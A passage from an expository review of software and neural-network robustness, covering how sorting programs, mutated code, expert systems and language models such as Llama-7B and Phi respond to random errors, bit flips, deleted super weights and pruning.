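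Bubble sort achieves this despite many more wrong answers from its comparisons. It can need 51 passes of 51 comparisons, or 2,601, of which about 260 would return a random answer. Quicksort needs about 270 comparisons on average, so only about 27 would return a random answer. Quicksort is faster because it uses each answer to do much more of the sorting, but this also means that each mistake does more damage.

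Ackley then had quicksort and merge sort make every comparison six times and accept the most common answer. This made them competitive with bubble sort in robustness, but it raised quicksort's total to about 1,600 comparisons, much closer to bubble sort's total. The efficient methods had been fragile largely because they didn't repeat any work.

But the form of the redundancy mattered too. In another test, the component was also "sticky", and half the time it simply repeated its previous answer:

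| Method | Average error with the sticky component |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Nearly 90 |
| Quicksort | Over 550 |
| Merge sort | Over 650 |
| Quicksort or merge sort, best of six answers | Over 250 |

Asking the same question six times in a row helps less when one wrong answer leads to another, just as voting fails when all the copies share a fault. Bubble sort, by contrast, returns to a pair of cards only after comparing many others, and each mistake moves a card only one place. Its error of 90 means the average card was less than two places from its correct position. So a conventional program can also degrade gradually, if its method provides further chances to correct mistakes.

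Ackley blames the fragility of ordinary software on a focus on only correctness and efficiency. Early computers were slow and expensive, so programmers removed every unnecessary step and left reliability to the hardware. He argues that this made less sense once many computers sat idle most of the time and could have checked their own results. He accepts that efficiency is essential when a task exceeds the available resources, as with the billion-item list.

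His test also favours bubble sort because only the comparisons were unreliable, while the sorting programs and the memory that held the cards worked perfectly. If faults struck the whole machine at a steady rate, a slower method like bubble sort would suffer more of them before it finished, and a change to one of its instructions could spoil every pass.

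## How programs and knowledge bases respond to random changes

Dijkstra and Ackley did not measure how often a random change ruins a program, but other researchers have. In most of their experiments, at least a third of the changes did no detectable harm, so the programs did not break every time a little of their memory changed. The experiments mostly used conventional software rather than expert systems, but both depend on exact matching and exact addresses.

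### Copying, deleting and swapping code

In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) measured mutational robustness, the share of random changes to a program's code that leave its tested behaviour the same. Their 22 programs ranged from sorting routines of about 30 lines to production software such as the search tool grep. Each change copied a random statement to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. For each program, they made at least 200 distinct versions with each kind of change. They did this in both the source code and the assembly code, the low-level instructions a compiler produces from it. They then ran every version on the program's tests.

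On average, 36.8 percent of the changed versions passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

Poor tests could produce the same result, because a test suite that never checks a feature can't detect damage to it. Schulte and colleagues therefore changed only code that the tests ran, and they counted versions that compiled to identical instructions only once. Robustness averaged 26.7 percent in the sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, and 29.8 percent in four programs with more than 1,600 tests each. It averaged 43.7 percent in the production software, where the tests ran less than 40 percent of the statements. Weak tests probably explain part of the overall average, but about a quarter of the changes passed even thorough tests.

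They also checked 35 surviving versions of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that had no further effect, and six did some needless extra work. At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original while running. There are many ways to write a correct sorting program, and a single random edit can sometimes turn one into another.

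*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different tool and programming language. Random changes can even repair bugs. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 surviving versions of each program. For eight of the programs, at least one version repaired a planted bug. *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution* (Renzullo, Forrest and Moses, 2017) also reported repairs for a bug among 200 surviving versions of look, a small dictionary program.

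In a further test of bubble sort, Schulte and colleagues required only that the changed versions compile and run without crashing, and 84.8 percent passed. Only about a quarter passed the proper tests, so more than half ran without crashing but didn't sort correctly. The traditional claim covers both programs that stop and programs that produce nonsense, and here wrong output was much more common than stopping.

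### Changing one value during a run

Changing the code affects every later run, but many soft errors change one value once. Danglot and colleagues studied such one-time changes in ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. In each run they altered a single value, either adding 1 to an integer or switching a true/false value. For a fixed set of inputs, they tried every place in the program where such a value occurred and every time the program used it. They checked the whole answer. For example, an encryption program passed only if decrypting its output gave back the original message.

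"Correctness Attraction: A Study of Stability of Software Behavior Under Runtime Perturbation" reports 2,917,701 runs of disturbed programs, of which 67.76 percent gave fully correct output. The paper calls this correctness attraction because a disturbed program often returns to the right answer.

One example program is a short loop that counts down from a starting number. At each step it divides the counter by four, drops the remainder, and merges the quotient into a running result, so that any binary digit that is 1 in the quotient becomes 1 in the result and stays 1. Starting from 8, the first quotient is 2 (10 in binary). When the counter reaches 7, the quotient is 1 (01), so the result becomes 3 (11). All later quotients are 1 or 0, so the result stays at 3.

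Suppose the program reads the counter as 8 instead of 7 at the second step:

| Step | Correct counter | Result, undisturbed | Result with 1 added at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 to 1 | 3 | 3 |

The result is wrong for one step, and then the third step supplies the missing digit, because 6 divided by 4 also gives 1. With starting numbers from 0 to 100, only five of 4,950 disturbed runs ended with the wrong result. All five came from adding 1 at the first step when the starting number was 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63. Each of these is one less than a power of two, so adding 1 creates a digit that the correct run never produces, and no later step can remove it.

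Whole programs varied much more than this example suggests:

| Program | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after reversing a true/false value |
|---|---|---|
| Canny (finds edges in images) | 94% | 72% |
| Laguerre (solves polynomial equations) | 90% | 84% |
| Longest common sequence | 89% | 55% |
| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| Zip (compresses text) | 76% | 0.8% |
| Sudoku solver | 68% | 53% |
| RSA (encryption) | 54% | 50% |
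| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| RC4 (encryption) | 38% | 8% |
| MD5 (computes a short fingerprint of a text) | 29% | 1% |

The overall 67.76 percent is weighted toward the programs and changes with the most runs, and 86 percent of the runs added 1 to an integer. If every program counts equally, the averages are 66 percent for adding 1 and 37 percent for reversing a true/false value. MD5's low score fits its purpose, since a useful fingerprint has to change whenever the text does. Robustness therefore depends partly on the task, and a program whose output must reflect every detail of its input can tolerate few errors.

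Whether an error does harm also depends on where it occurs. Quicksort used an integer in 41 places. Adding 1 to the integer never did harm at 19 of them and always did harm at three. Of quicksort's 151,444 runs with an added 1, 33,919 went wrong. Only 564 of those stopped with an error. The other 98 percent returned a wrong list without warning, the same pattern as in the damaged bubble sorts.

### Why the output stayed correct

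Danglot and colleagues examined some of the most robust places by hand and found seven reasons the output stayed correct. Most involve some kind of slack in the program.

Sometimes a changed value still worked because the program didn't need that particular one. Quicksort can split its list around any item, so a different choice changes how long the sorting takes but not the result. Sometimes the program reached the same answer by another route. In Laguerre, reversing one check usually made the program use a different check that was also valid.

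Programs that approach an answer by repeated improvement could continue from the disturbed value. For the same reason, an extra pass through the linear regression program's main loop did no harm. Other errors made the program set aside more memory than it needed. For example, adding 1 to the size of the Sudoku grid created an empty row that the solver never used. The solver also usually found the right solution after an error erased one of the given numbers, because the remaining numbers still determined it.

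Later operations cancelled other errors. When the edge detector made one pixel slightly too bright, averaging it with its neighbours removed the difference. The 100-cue network tolerates errors in much the same way.

The last reason was a weakness of the experiment. MD5 could skip most passes of one loop without error only because all the test texts were 100 characters long. With a 10,000-character text, skipping those passes broke the output. The researchers concede that such cases may have inflated all their percentages.

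The 2023 Shape of Code blog post *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* cites a study by Cho, which found that more than 80 percent of radiation-induced bit flips had no detectable effect on how programs behaved.

### Errors that fade before they reach the output

Most computing operations lose information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so a program that mistakenly adds 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 5 still continues with the correct result. A long program has many such steps, so an error has many chances to disappear.

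Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, tested how random errors affected ten programs that a computer had evolved to calculate the Fibonacci numbers by recombining and selecting earlier versions. Each program was a tree of nested operations with between 771 and 131,159 parts. He replaced the value at each point in the tree with a random integer and checked whether the final answer changed. Across 9,743,720 such errors, 99.7 percent of the test outputs stayed the same.

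The share of errors that survived fell exponentially with distance. An error $d$ levels below the output reached it with a probability of roughly

$$e^{-d/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \text{ between 3 and 5}.$$

At ten levels, that is between 4 and 14 percent. Some errors disappeared when the program multiplied them by zero. Most of the rest stopped at a function that would have returned its default value anyway. The size of the error hardly mattered. In the largest tree, adding 1 changed the output at 0.127 percent of points, and substituting a random integer changed it at 0.121 percent.

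Fading changes the arithmetic of long chains. Without fading, the 100-step derivation with a failure rate of 0.01 per step succeeds with probability 0.37. If errors fade with $\lambda = 4$, almost all the danger comes from the last few steps. The expected number of errors that reach the output is

$$0.01 \times \left(1 + e^{-1/4} + e^{-2/4} + \cdots\right) \approx 0.045,$$

so the output is correct about 96 percent of the time. Which calculation applies depends on the chain. A logical proof with a missing step is no longer a proof, but a calculation with one wrong number may still give the right result.

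Langdon's trees were an unusually favourable case for robustness, because he let them evolve for 1,000 generations without limiting their size, and they filled up with operations that contributed nothing. Even before he disturbed them, half the trees made errors on the 20 Fibonacci numbers used as tests. But ordinary software shows a similar effect of depth. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon changed the source code of VIPS, an image-processing program written in C, and more than 53 percent of the changed versions compiled and gave identical output. Apart from errors the program itself detected, almost no change deeper than 30 nested functions affected the output.

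Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, found much less fading of errors when they studied real bugs. They compared faulty and corrected versions of 329 Java methods (short routines within a program) in 258,372 runs. The bug's effect was visible outside the method in 54 percent of the runs. In the rest, the bug changed no data, so no error arose inside a method and then disappeared before the method finished. When they planted artificial bugs instead, 3.7 percent of runs contained an error that never left the method.

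Errors faded more often over longer distances, which agrees with Langdon. In a compiler with real bugs, 11.4 percent of 528 runs contained an error that disappeared before it reached the program's final output. In about a third of the methods, the fix changed the returned value directly or added an early exit, which left no room for an error to fade. Known bugs are the ones that somebody noticed, so a collection of them will underrepresent bugs whose effects usually disappear, a bias that random hardware faults don't have.

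Still, Jahangirova and colleagues found that many altered statements do no harm because they happen to leave every value unchanged, not because the program recovers from an error. Survival figures for altered code therefore don't measure recovery alone. Langdon found the same in VIPS, where errors faded in only about 10 percent of cases, far below the share of changes that did no harm. The experiments of Danglot and colleagues are better evidence of recovery because they altered a value in every run.

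### Continuing after a memory error

Ordinary programs are fragile partly because of what happens after an error. A program written in C can write past the end of the memory reserved for an item and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, built a compiler that makes programs keep running after such errors. The compiled program discards any write outside the reserved memory and supplies an invented value for any read outside it.

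They compared three builds of five widely used programs with known memory errors:

| Program | Standard build | Build that stops at a memory error | Build that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (email) | Crashes before the user can read any mail | Stops at the same stage | Works normally |
| Apache (web server) | The affected process crashes and Apache replaces it | The affected process stops and Apache replaces it | Works normally |
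| Sendmail (mail delivery) | Corrupts its memory, which may let an attacker take control | Stops while starting up | Rejects the malicious address and continues |
| Midnight Commander (file manager) | Crashes | Stops | Shows a link as broken and continues |
| Mutt (email) | Crashes | Stops before the user can do anything | Can't open one folder, but opens others |

In Apache, the discarded data had no use because the program's rules could refer to only ten pieces of a web address, and it had room to record all ten. In Mutt, discarding the extra characters shortened a folder's name, so the mail server replied that no such folder existed. The compiler had turned a fatal error into an ordinary one that Mutt already had instructions for handling.

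Midnight Commander has a loop that searches for a slash and would run forever if the invented values never included one. The compiler therefore cycles through the small integers, supplying 0 and 1 most often because programs read those values most often.

Rinard and colleagues attribute their success to short error propagation distances. A server handles requests one at a time, so damage to one request rarely affects another. They expected the method to work less well for numerical programs, where one wrong value can spread through the whole calculation.

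Their results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the same program can be fragile or robust depending on how a machine runs it. But the tests used bugs triggered by unusual inputs, not random damage to memory. The method would detect a damaged pointer only if it pointed outside every valid item. It would miss the flip that made the bird rule loop forever, because the new address was valid.

### Rules with numbers attached

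Many expert systems attach numbers to their knowledge, and a small change in a number can do much less harm than a change in a symbol. MYCIN gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $a$ and $b$, the combined certainty is

$$a + b(1-a).$$

Suppose three rules identify the same bacterium with certainties of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two combine to 0.80, and adding the third gives 0.88. If noise reduces the first rule's certainty to 0.4, the result falls only to 0.82. If that rule is lost, the result is 0.70. The program's choice of bacterium changes only if another candidate already had a certainty close to 0.88.

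A belief network, which links variables such as diseases and symptoms by probabilities, can tolerate noise in a similar way. If a disease has prior odds of 1 to 100, ten independent symptoms that each double the odds multiply them by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. If each doubling is wrong by a random factor, typically about 1.4 in either direction, the disease would fall below even odds in about one case in 60. Multiplying odds adds their logarithms, so the ten errors partly cancel, as random errors in a neural network's weights do.

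This protection comes from adding up several pieces of evidence, so a conclusion that depends on a single rule has none. The errors must also be independent, as with a network's weights. Certainty numbers don't protect against changes to a rule's text. If a change makes the rule name the wrong bacterium, the program gives the wrong conclusion the rule's full certainty. In a purely logical knowledge base, a false fact may have no number to limit its influence.

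### Limits of the survival figures

Tests can be unreliable as well as incomplete. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026) found that changing a program's code can make tests flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. When a test is flaky, a single pass is weak evidence that a change did no harm.

Some of the changes were also mild. Adding 1 to the size of the Sudoku grid never broke the solver, but subtracting 1 always did, because the grid no longer had room for all the numbers. In one comparison, Danglot and colleagues found that 77 percent of runs survived adding 1 to a value and 63 percent survived setting it to zero. Schulte and colleagues rearranged statements that a programmer had written, so each statement still made sense on its own, whereas a bit flip can produce an instruction or address that no programmer would have written.

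These figures also mostly concern one change at a time, which matters more for the dispute with connectionists. If each change to a program independently had a 36.8 percent chance of being harmless, only 5 percent of programs would still work after three changes, and about one in 22,000 after ten. By contrast, the 100-cue network still recognizes a sparrow after any 30 deletions. Schulte and colleagues produced working versions of a sorting program 250 changes away from the original, but they discarded every version that failed along the way, and random damage involves no such selection.

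The survival figures also don't show how bad the failures were. They count a sorting program as failed whether it returns a list with two neighbouring numbers swapped or the whole list in reverse order. Ackley's sorting test did measure the size of the errors.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would give a symbolic program and a neural network the same task, such as classifying animals, and the same kind of memory. Both would start with equal accuracy. The experimenter would then flip each stored bit with the same small probability in both systems, test them on many animals, and repeat this at increasing fault rates. The results for each system should include the shares of correct answers, silent errors and crashes, and how far wrong the silent errors were, since mistaking a penguin for a fish is a smaller error than mistaking it for an insect.

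The task would have to be large. With a small one, most of the flips would hit the program that runs each system, and the experiment would mainly compare two pieces of conventional software. Suppose each program takes up 8,000 bits. It would then receive 96 percent of the flips in the system with the 312-bit bird rule, and 71 percent in the one with the 100 weights. With a million 32-bit weights and a knowledge base of similar size, almost all the flips would hit stored knowledge.

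The experimenter should also run the test with and without protecting the programs that run the two systems. If the network declines gradually and the knowledge base collapses even when those programs are protected, the difference comes from how they store knowledge, as connectionists argue. If the difference appears only when the programs are unprotected, it comes from the software and the machine. In a third comparison, the experimenter would give the knowledge base as much spare capacity as the network, for example by storing several independent rules for each conclusion. If the two curves then matched, spare capacity would explain the difference better than the way they store knowledge.

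## How large neural networks respond to damaged weights

The classic lesion studies deleted weights or added small random errors to them. A memory fault instead flips bits, and how much a flip changes a weight depends on the format used to store it. Whether today's networks, with billions of weights, still degrade gracefully therefore depends partly on that format, not only on their design and training.

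### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many language models store each weight in 16-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent $e$ and ten hold a fraction $m$:

$$\text{weight} = \pm\, 2^{\,e-15}\left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the fraction is 0. One flip can turn it into any of these:

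| Bit that flips | New weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Second bit of the exponent | 0.002 |
| Top bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. This bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, and nearly all weights are that small. In the 100-cue bird network, where each weight is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, this flip raises one weight to about 655. The network then classifies every animal with that cue as a bird, whatever its other 99 cues are.

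A flipped bit can do more damage in formats with a longer exponent. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI, eight bits hold the exponent, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The result is the same in ordinary 32-bit floating point, which also has an eight-bit exponent.

An 8-bit integer format limits how far a single bit flip can move a weight. It stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced levels, and the computer multiplies that level by a scale factor shared by a group of weights. A flip moves the weight by 1, 2, 4 or some other power of two steps, up to 128. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, a step is about 0.004, so the worst flip moves a weight by about 0.5. But the scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there can still corrupt the whole group.

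A random bit flip in a floating-point weight is a poor approximation of a small random error, because most flips barely change the weight, but about one in 16 makes it enormous.

### Random damage and single flips in image networks

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the old lesion methods to AlexNet, an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. The intact network achieved this for 79.1 percent of the pictures, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. They then set a random half of the weights in one layer to zero. The convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, gave these results:

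| Damaged layer | Accuracy after losing half its weights |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
| Second | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth | At least 70.8% |

Removing 80 percent of the weights from either of two later layers, which had been trained with dropout, lowered performance by less than 5 percent. Removing whole units did more harm than removing the same number of weights at random, probably because a unit that loses half its weights can still pass on part of its information. When Cheney and colleagues also added noise as large as the normal spread of the weights to any layer after the second, performance fell by less than 6 percent.

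Most of AlexNet therefore degraded much as connectionists would expect. The first layer was the exception, probably because every later layer depends on its output. These figures come from damaging one layer at a time, so they don't show how the network would perform if every layer were damaged this way at once.

Two years later, in *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) described the response of image networks to bit flips as "graceless degradation." They studied 19 networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, and called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single bit in it could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In each network, between 40 and 99 percent of the weights were vulnerable, and in most networks about half were. The main cause of this vulnerability was flips in the top exponent bit. In the five networks for which they report the direction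 of the flips, only changes from 0 to 1 did serious harm.

About half the weights were not vulnerable because the networks' activation function sets a unit's output to zero when its total input is negative. A huge negative weight silences the unit, which the network can usually tolerate, while a huge positive weight sends an enormous signal onward. When Hong and colleagues used an activation function that lets negative signals through, the vulnerable share of weights in one small network rose from 50 to 99 percent.

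Doubling the width of that network did not reduce the vulnerable share, which stayed at 50 percent, and dropout lowered it by at most about six percentage points. This fits El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's proof that no network can tolerate a failed unit whose signal has no size limit. When Hong and colleagues capped the units' output at 6 in a version of AlexNet, the vulnerable share fell from 47 to 3 percent.

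But a weight counts as vulnerable if flipping its most harmful bit does serious harm, and a random flip usually hits a different bit. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, Hong and colleagues estimated that 42.1 percent of the weights were vulnerable. If only one of the 32 bits in each vulnerable weight is dangerous, about 1.3 percent of random flips do serious harm. Deliberately chosen flips are therefore far more harmful than random ones.

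### A weight that Llama-7B cannot lose

In these image networks, the danger came from making a weight huge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to write. Removing one such "super weight" raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

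Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a Transformer, a stack of blocks that update a list of numbers for each token. In Llama-7B, the list has 4,096 entries. Through an arrangement called a skip connection, each block adds its results to the list instead of replacing it, so a very large number that enters early stays there through the later blocks.

Apple's *The Super Weight* gives the position of Llama-7B's super weight and describes what it does:

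1. Inside an early block, the model expands the running list into a longer one and then compresses it again with a table of weights called the down-projection.
2. The super weight is one entry in that table. It multiplies one number in the longer list and adds the result to one number in the running list.
3. The result is exceptionally large, and the skip connections carry it through the rest of the network.
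4. This large number makes stopwords, very common words such as "the", less likely in the output. Without the super weight, stopwords become much more likely and the text turns into gibberish.

Sun et al. described such large activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* before anyone traced them to single weights. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it runs, and a few were as much as 100,000 times larger than others. These few stayed largely the same whatever the input, and the models relied on them as bias terms, which work like thresholds.

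Deleting the super weight is like moving the bird network's threshold for every animal at once. Lesion studies usually spare the bias weights, but in Llama-7B something that works like a bias depends on an ordinary weight, so random deletion can disrupt it.

Random damage rarely removes the super weight. If an experimenter deletes a random 1 percent of the weights, the super weight survives in 99 of every 100 damaged copies. The average score would then fall only slightly from this cause, although one copy in 100 could no longer write a sentence.

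### Whether newer models have super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models for which Yu and colleagues had listed super weights. They measured perplexity and accuracy on four-option science questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
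|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rate the right option above three others, which it can sometimes do even when it can no longer write. Studies that measure damage only by multiple-choice scores may therefore miss part of it.

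Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But these models may still have super weights, which Yu and colleagues had located by looking for spikes in the activations, not by size. A large weight need not be a super weight: the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet deleting them had no measurable effect. Llama-3.1-8B also has nearly the same design as Llama-3-8B, which has three super weights.

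In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for activation spikes in four mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. All four models had spikes and therefore candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel deleted them, and deleting three weights was enough to cause this.

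Wesel suggests that most of these models escape because their training spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which makes it hard for one weight to affect every token. He did not test this explanation, and large spikes remained in the other models after the deletions, so his method may have missed the weights responsible. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to many openly available models of this kind, so spreading work over experts evidently does not guarantee that they matter equally.

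OLMo-1B can learn to work without its super weight. In *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, the experimenter deleted the weight and trained a small patch to one row of the matrix that had contained it. The patch restored about 93 percent of the lost performance, using a new pattern spread over many weights instead of recreating the old one. This is a single informal experiment, but it suggests that the task never required one indispensable weight, even though ordinary training produced one.

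### One flip and two flips in three language models

Researchers choose which super weights to delete. For random faults in language models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026). They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice reasoning, mathematics and writing code. Each run flipped one bit at a random place in the stored weights or activations, which were in 16-bit floating point, and every question had ten runs. Huang and colleagues changed only the network's own numbers, as a lesion study does, whereas Chai and colleagues flipped bits in a processor's registers.

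Averaged over the 13 tasks, Phi's accuracy was:

| Damage to one weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| One flipped bit | 63.97% |
| Two flipped bits | 61.92% |

This looks like graceful degradation, but the average combines many harmless flips with a few disastrous ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.00 percent without faults. When the flip struck the top exponent bit of an activation, the score was 62.79 percent. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so it should lower the average by about

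$$\frac{84.00 - 62.79}{16} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

The measured loss from such faults on BoolQ averaged 1.29 points, so this one bit could account for nearly all of it. The match may be partly luck, because the single-bit figures are noisy. Flips in the other positions gave scores from 80.46 to 92.89 percent, and the top of that range is well above the fault-free score.

Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from bit flips in integer formats, then 16-bit floating point, then 32-bit, and worst in bfloat16. This is the order that the formats' exponents suggest. The last two formats have equally long exponents, but a random flip in a 32-bit number is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit. That advantage disappears if every stored bit has the same chance of flipping, because a 32-bit model has twice as many bits.

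### When the flip happens

A language model first reads the whole prompt, then produces the first token of its answer, and then adds the remaining tokens one at a time. Huang and colleagues injected faults at each stage. The table gives Phi's accuracy on BoolQ and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs:

| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, activation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, activation | HumanEval, weight |
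|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84.00% | 84.00% | 54.27% | 54.27% |
| Reading the prompt | 82.71% | 81.67% | 52.44% | 50.61% |
| First token | 79.35% | 83.11% | 50.00% | 49.39% |
| Later tokens | 84.00% | 84.00% | 53.82% | 53.42% |

On BoolQ the first token is the answer, so a later fault can't change it. A HumanEval answer is a program of many tokens, and a wrong token can cause errors in later ones. Flipped weights did more harm than flipped activations on HumanEval because the weights stay wrong for the rest of the answer.

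Within a long answer, faults do more harm at some tokens than at others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and the 64th token. At most steps Phi still solved the problem almost every time, but at two its success rate fell by up to 10 percent. They suggest that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in the calculation.

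The model also keeps a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and uses it for each new token. Flips in this cache did less harm than flips in the weights. On a set of science questions, they lowered scores by between 0.23 and 0.78 percentage points on average. Individual results again varied widely. Phi scored 82.50 percent with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33 percent with faults in layer 9's, a difference Huang and colleagues could not explain.

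Mixture-of-experts models tolerated flipped weights better than ordinary models did. A flip while the model processed the prompt lowered the BoolQ score of the ordinary version of Phi by 2.33 points and that of the mixture-of-experts version by 1.50. Only 20 to 30 percent of the experts were active during these tasks, so many flips hit weights that the model didn't use. A fault in the router could do severe damage, but the router contains less than 0.1 percent of the weights.

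All three main models date from 2023 or 2024 and have fewer than 9 billion weights. The figures are a guide to how faults spread through a Transformer, not to how often the largest current models would go wrong.

### How errors shrink, and why some do not

Huang and colleagues report that Transformers partly correct their own errors. They injected the same kind of fault into each of Phi's 32 blocks while the model produced the first token of its answer to a science question. Accuracy was 85.20 percent without faults, between 81.26 and 82.21 percent with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and just over 80 percent with a fault in one of the last three. An early error passes through many more steps that can reduce it than a late one does, as Langdon found in conventional programs.

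The correction in Phi was much weaker, however. Even a fault in an early block lost Phi 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 for a fault near the end. If errors had faded as fast as in Langdon's evolved programs, early faults would have done almost no harm.

Huang and colleagues credit the activation functions and skip connections with most of the correction. A further step helps to explain why it fails for very large errors. Before each main stage of its work, a block rescales the running list so that its numbers have a typical size of 1. Phi's list has 3,072 numbers. Suppose they are all about 1, and a fault adds an error to one of them:

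| Error | Damaged number after rescaling | Every other number after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 11 | 0.98 |
| 32,768 | About 55 | 0.002 |

The smaller error hardly changes the other 3,071 numbers, and later blocks can still use them. When the larger error is rescaled, the damaged number is kept within limits, but the others shrink almost to zero. The skip connections then carry the error onward, so the same thing happens in the next block.

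The harm also depends on where in a block the fault occurs. In the last block, faults in the down-projection did the most harm, lowering Phi's score on BoolQ to 76.78 percent, and faults in the step that expands the list of numbers did the least. Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, where it averages out, while compression concentrates it. This is plausible, but they infer it from comparing a few parts that differ in more than size.

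### Removing layers and repairing the gap

Researchers also use "self-repair" for a stronger effect, in which the rest of a network takes over the work of a removed part without further training. The shrinking of errors in Phi is weaker evidence, because nothing was removed and only one number was damaged. Super weights are evidence against a general capacity for self-repair, because the rest of OLMo-1B could not compensate when two of them were deleted, and its perplexity rose to 47,951.

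*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes removing the deeper layers of several language models and then training what was left to turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Performance fell little when 30 to 50 percent of the model was removed, but it fell sharply as the number of remaining weights approached one billion. The number of remaining weights predicted the final result better than the percentage of layers kept.

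This supports the view that damage resistance depends on spare capacity, since the outcome depended on how much of the network remained for the task. It is weak evidence of self-repair because the models were trained after the damage, and representing a text is easier than writing one. Like the patch to OLMo-1B, the experiment shows that a damaged network can learn to work without its missing parts.

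Large networks can keep working without retraining after losing many weights, depending on which ones are removed. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, who could remove 30 to 50 percent of the weights in pretrained language models, starting with the smallest. Beyond a certain point, performance collapsed quickly. Guest and colleagues found a similar threshold when they scaled down the weights in their naming network. Removing the smallest weights does nearly the least damage possible, so these percentages overstate how much random deletion a model can survive.

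### Noise in every weight

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of small language models after different amounts of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The amounts ranged from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. The same noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. With enough noise, a longer-trained model performed worse than one that had stopped earlier, even though it had performed better before the damage. Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image network, whose accuracy under noise peaked before training ended.

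The noise tests used models with at most 90 million weights. Springer and colleagues found a related effect in a larger model, OLMo-1B. Pretraining it beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens made it perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. They did not find this in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so size may delay the effect.

The method of training matters as well as its length. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust weights during training. They measured how securely a model held its right answers with a ratio:

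$$\frac{\text{score of the right token} - \text{average score of the wrong tokens}}{\text{spread of the wrong tokens' scores}}.$$

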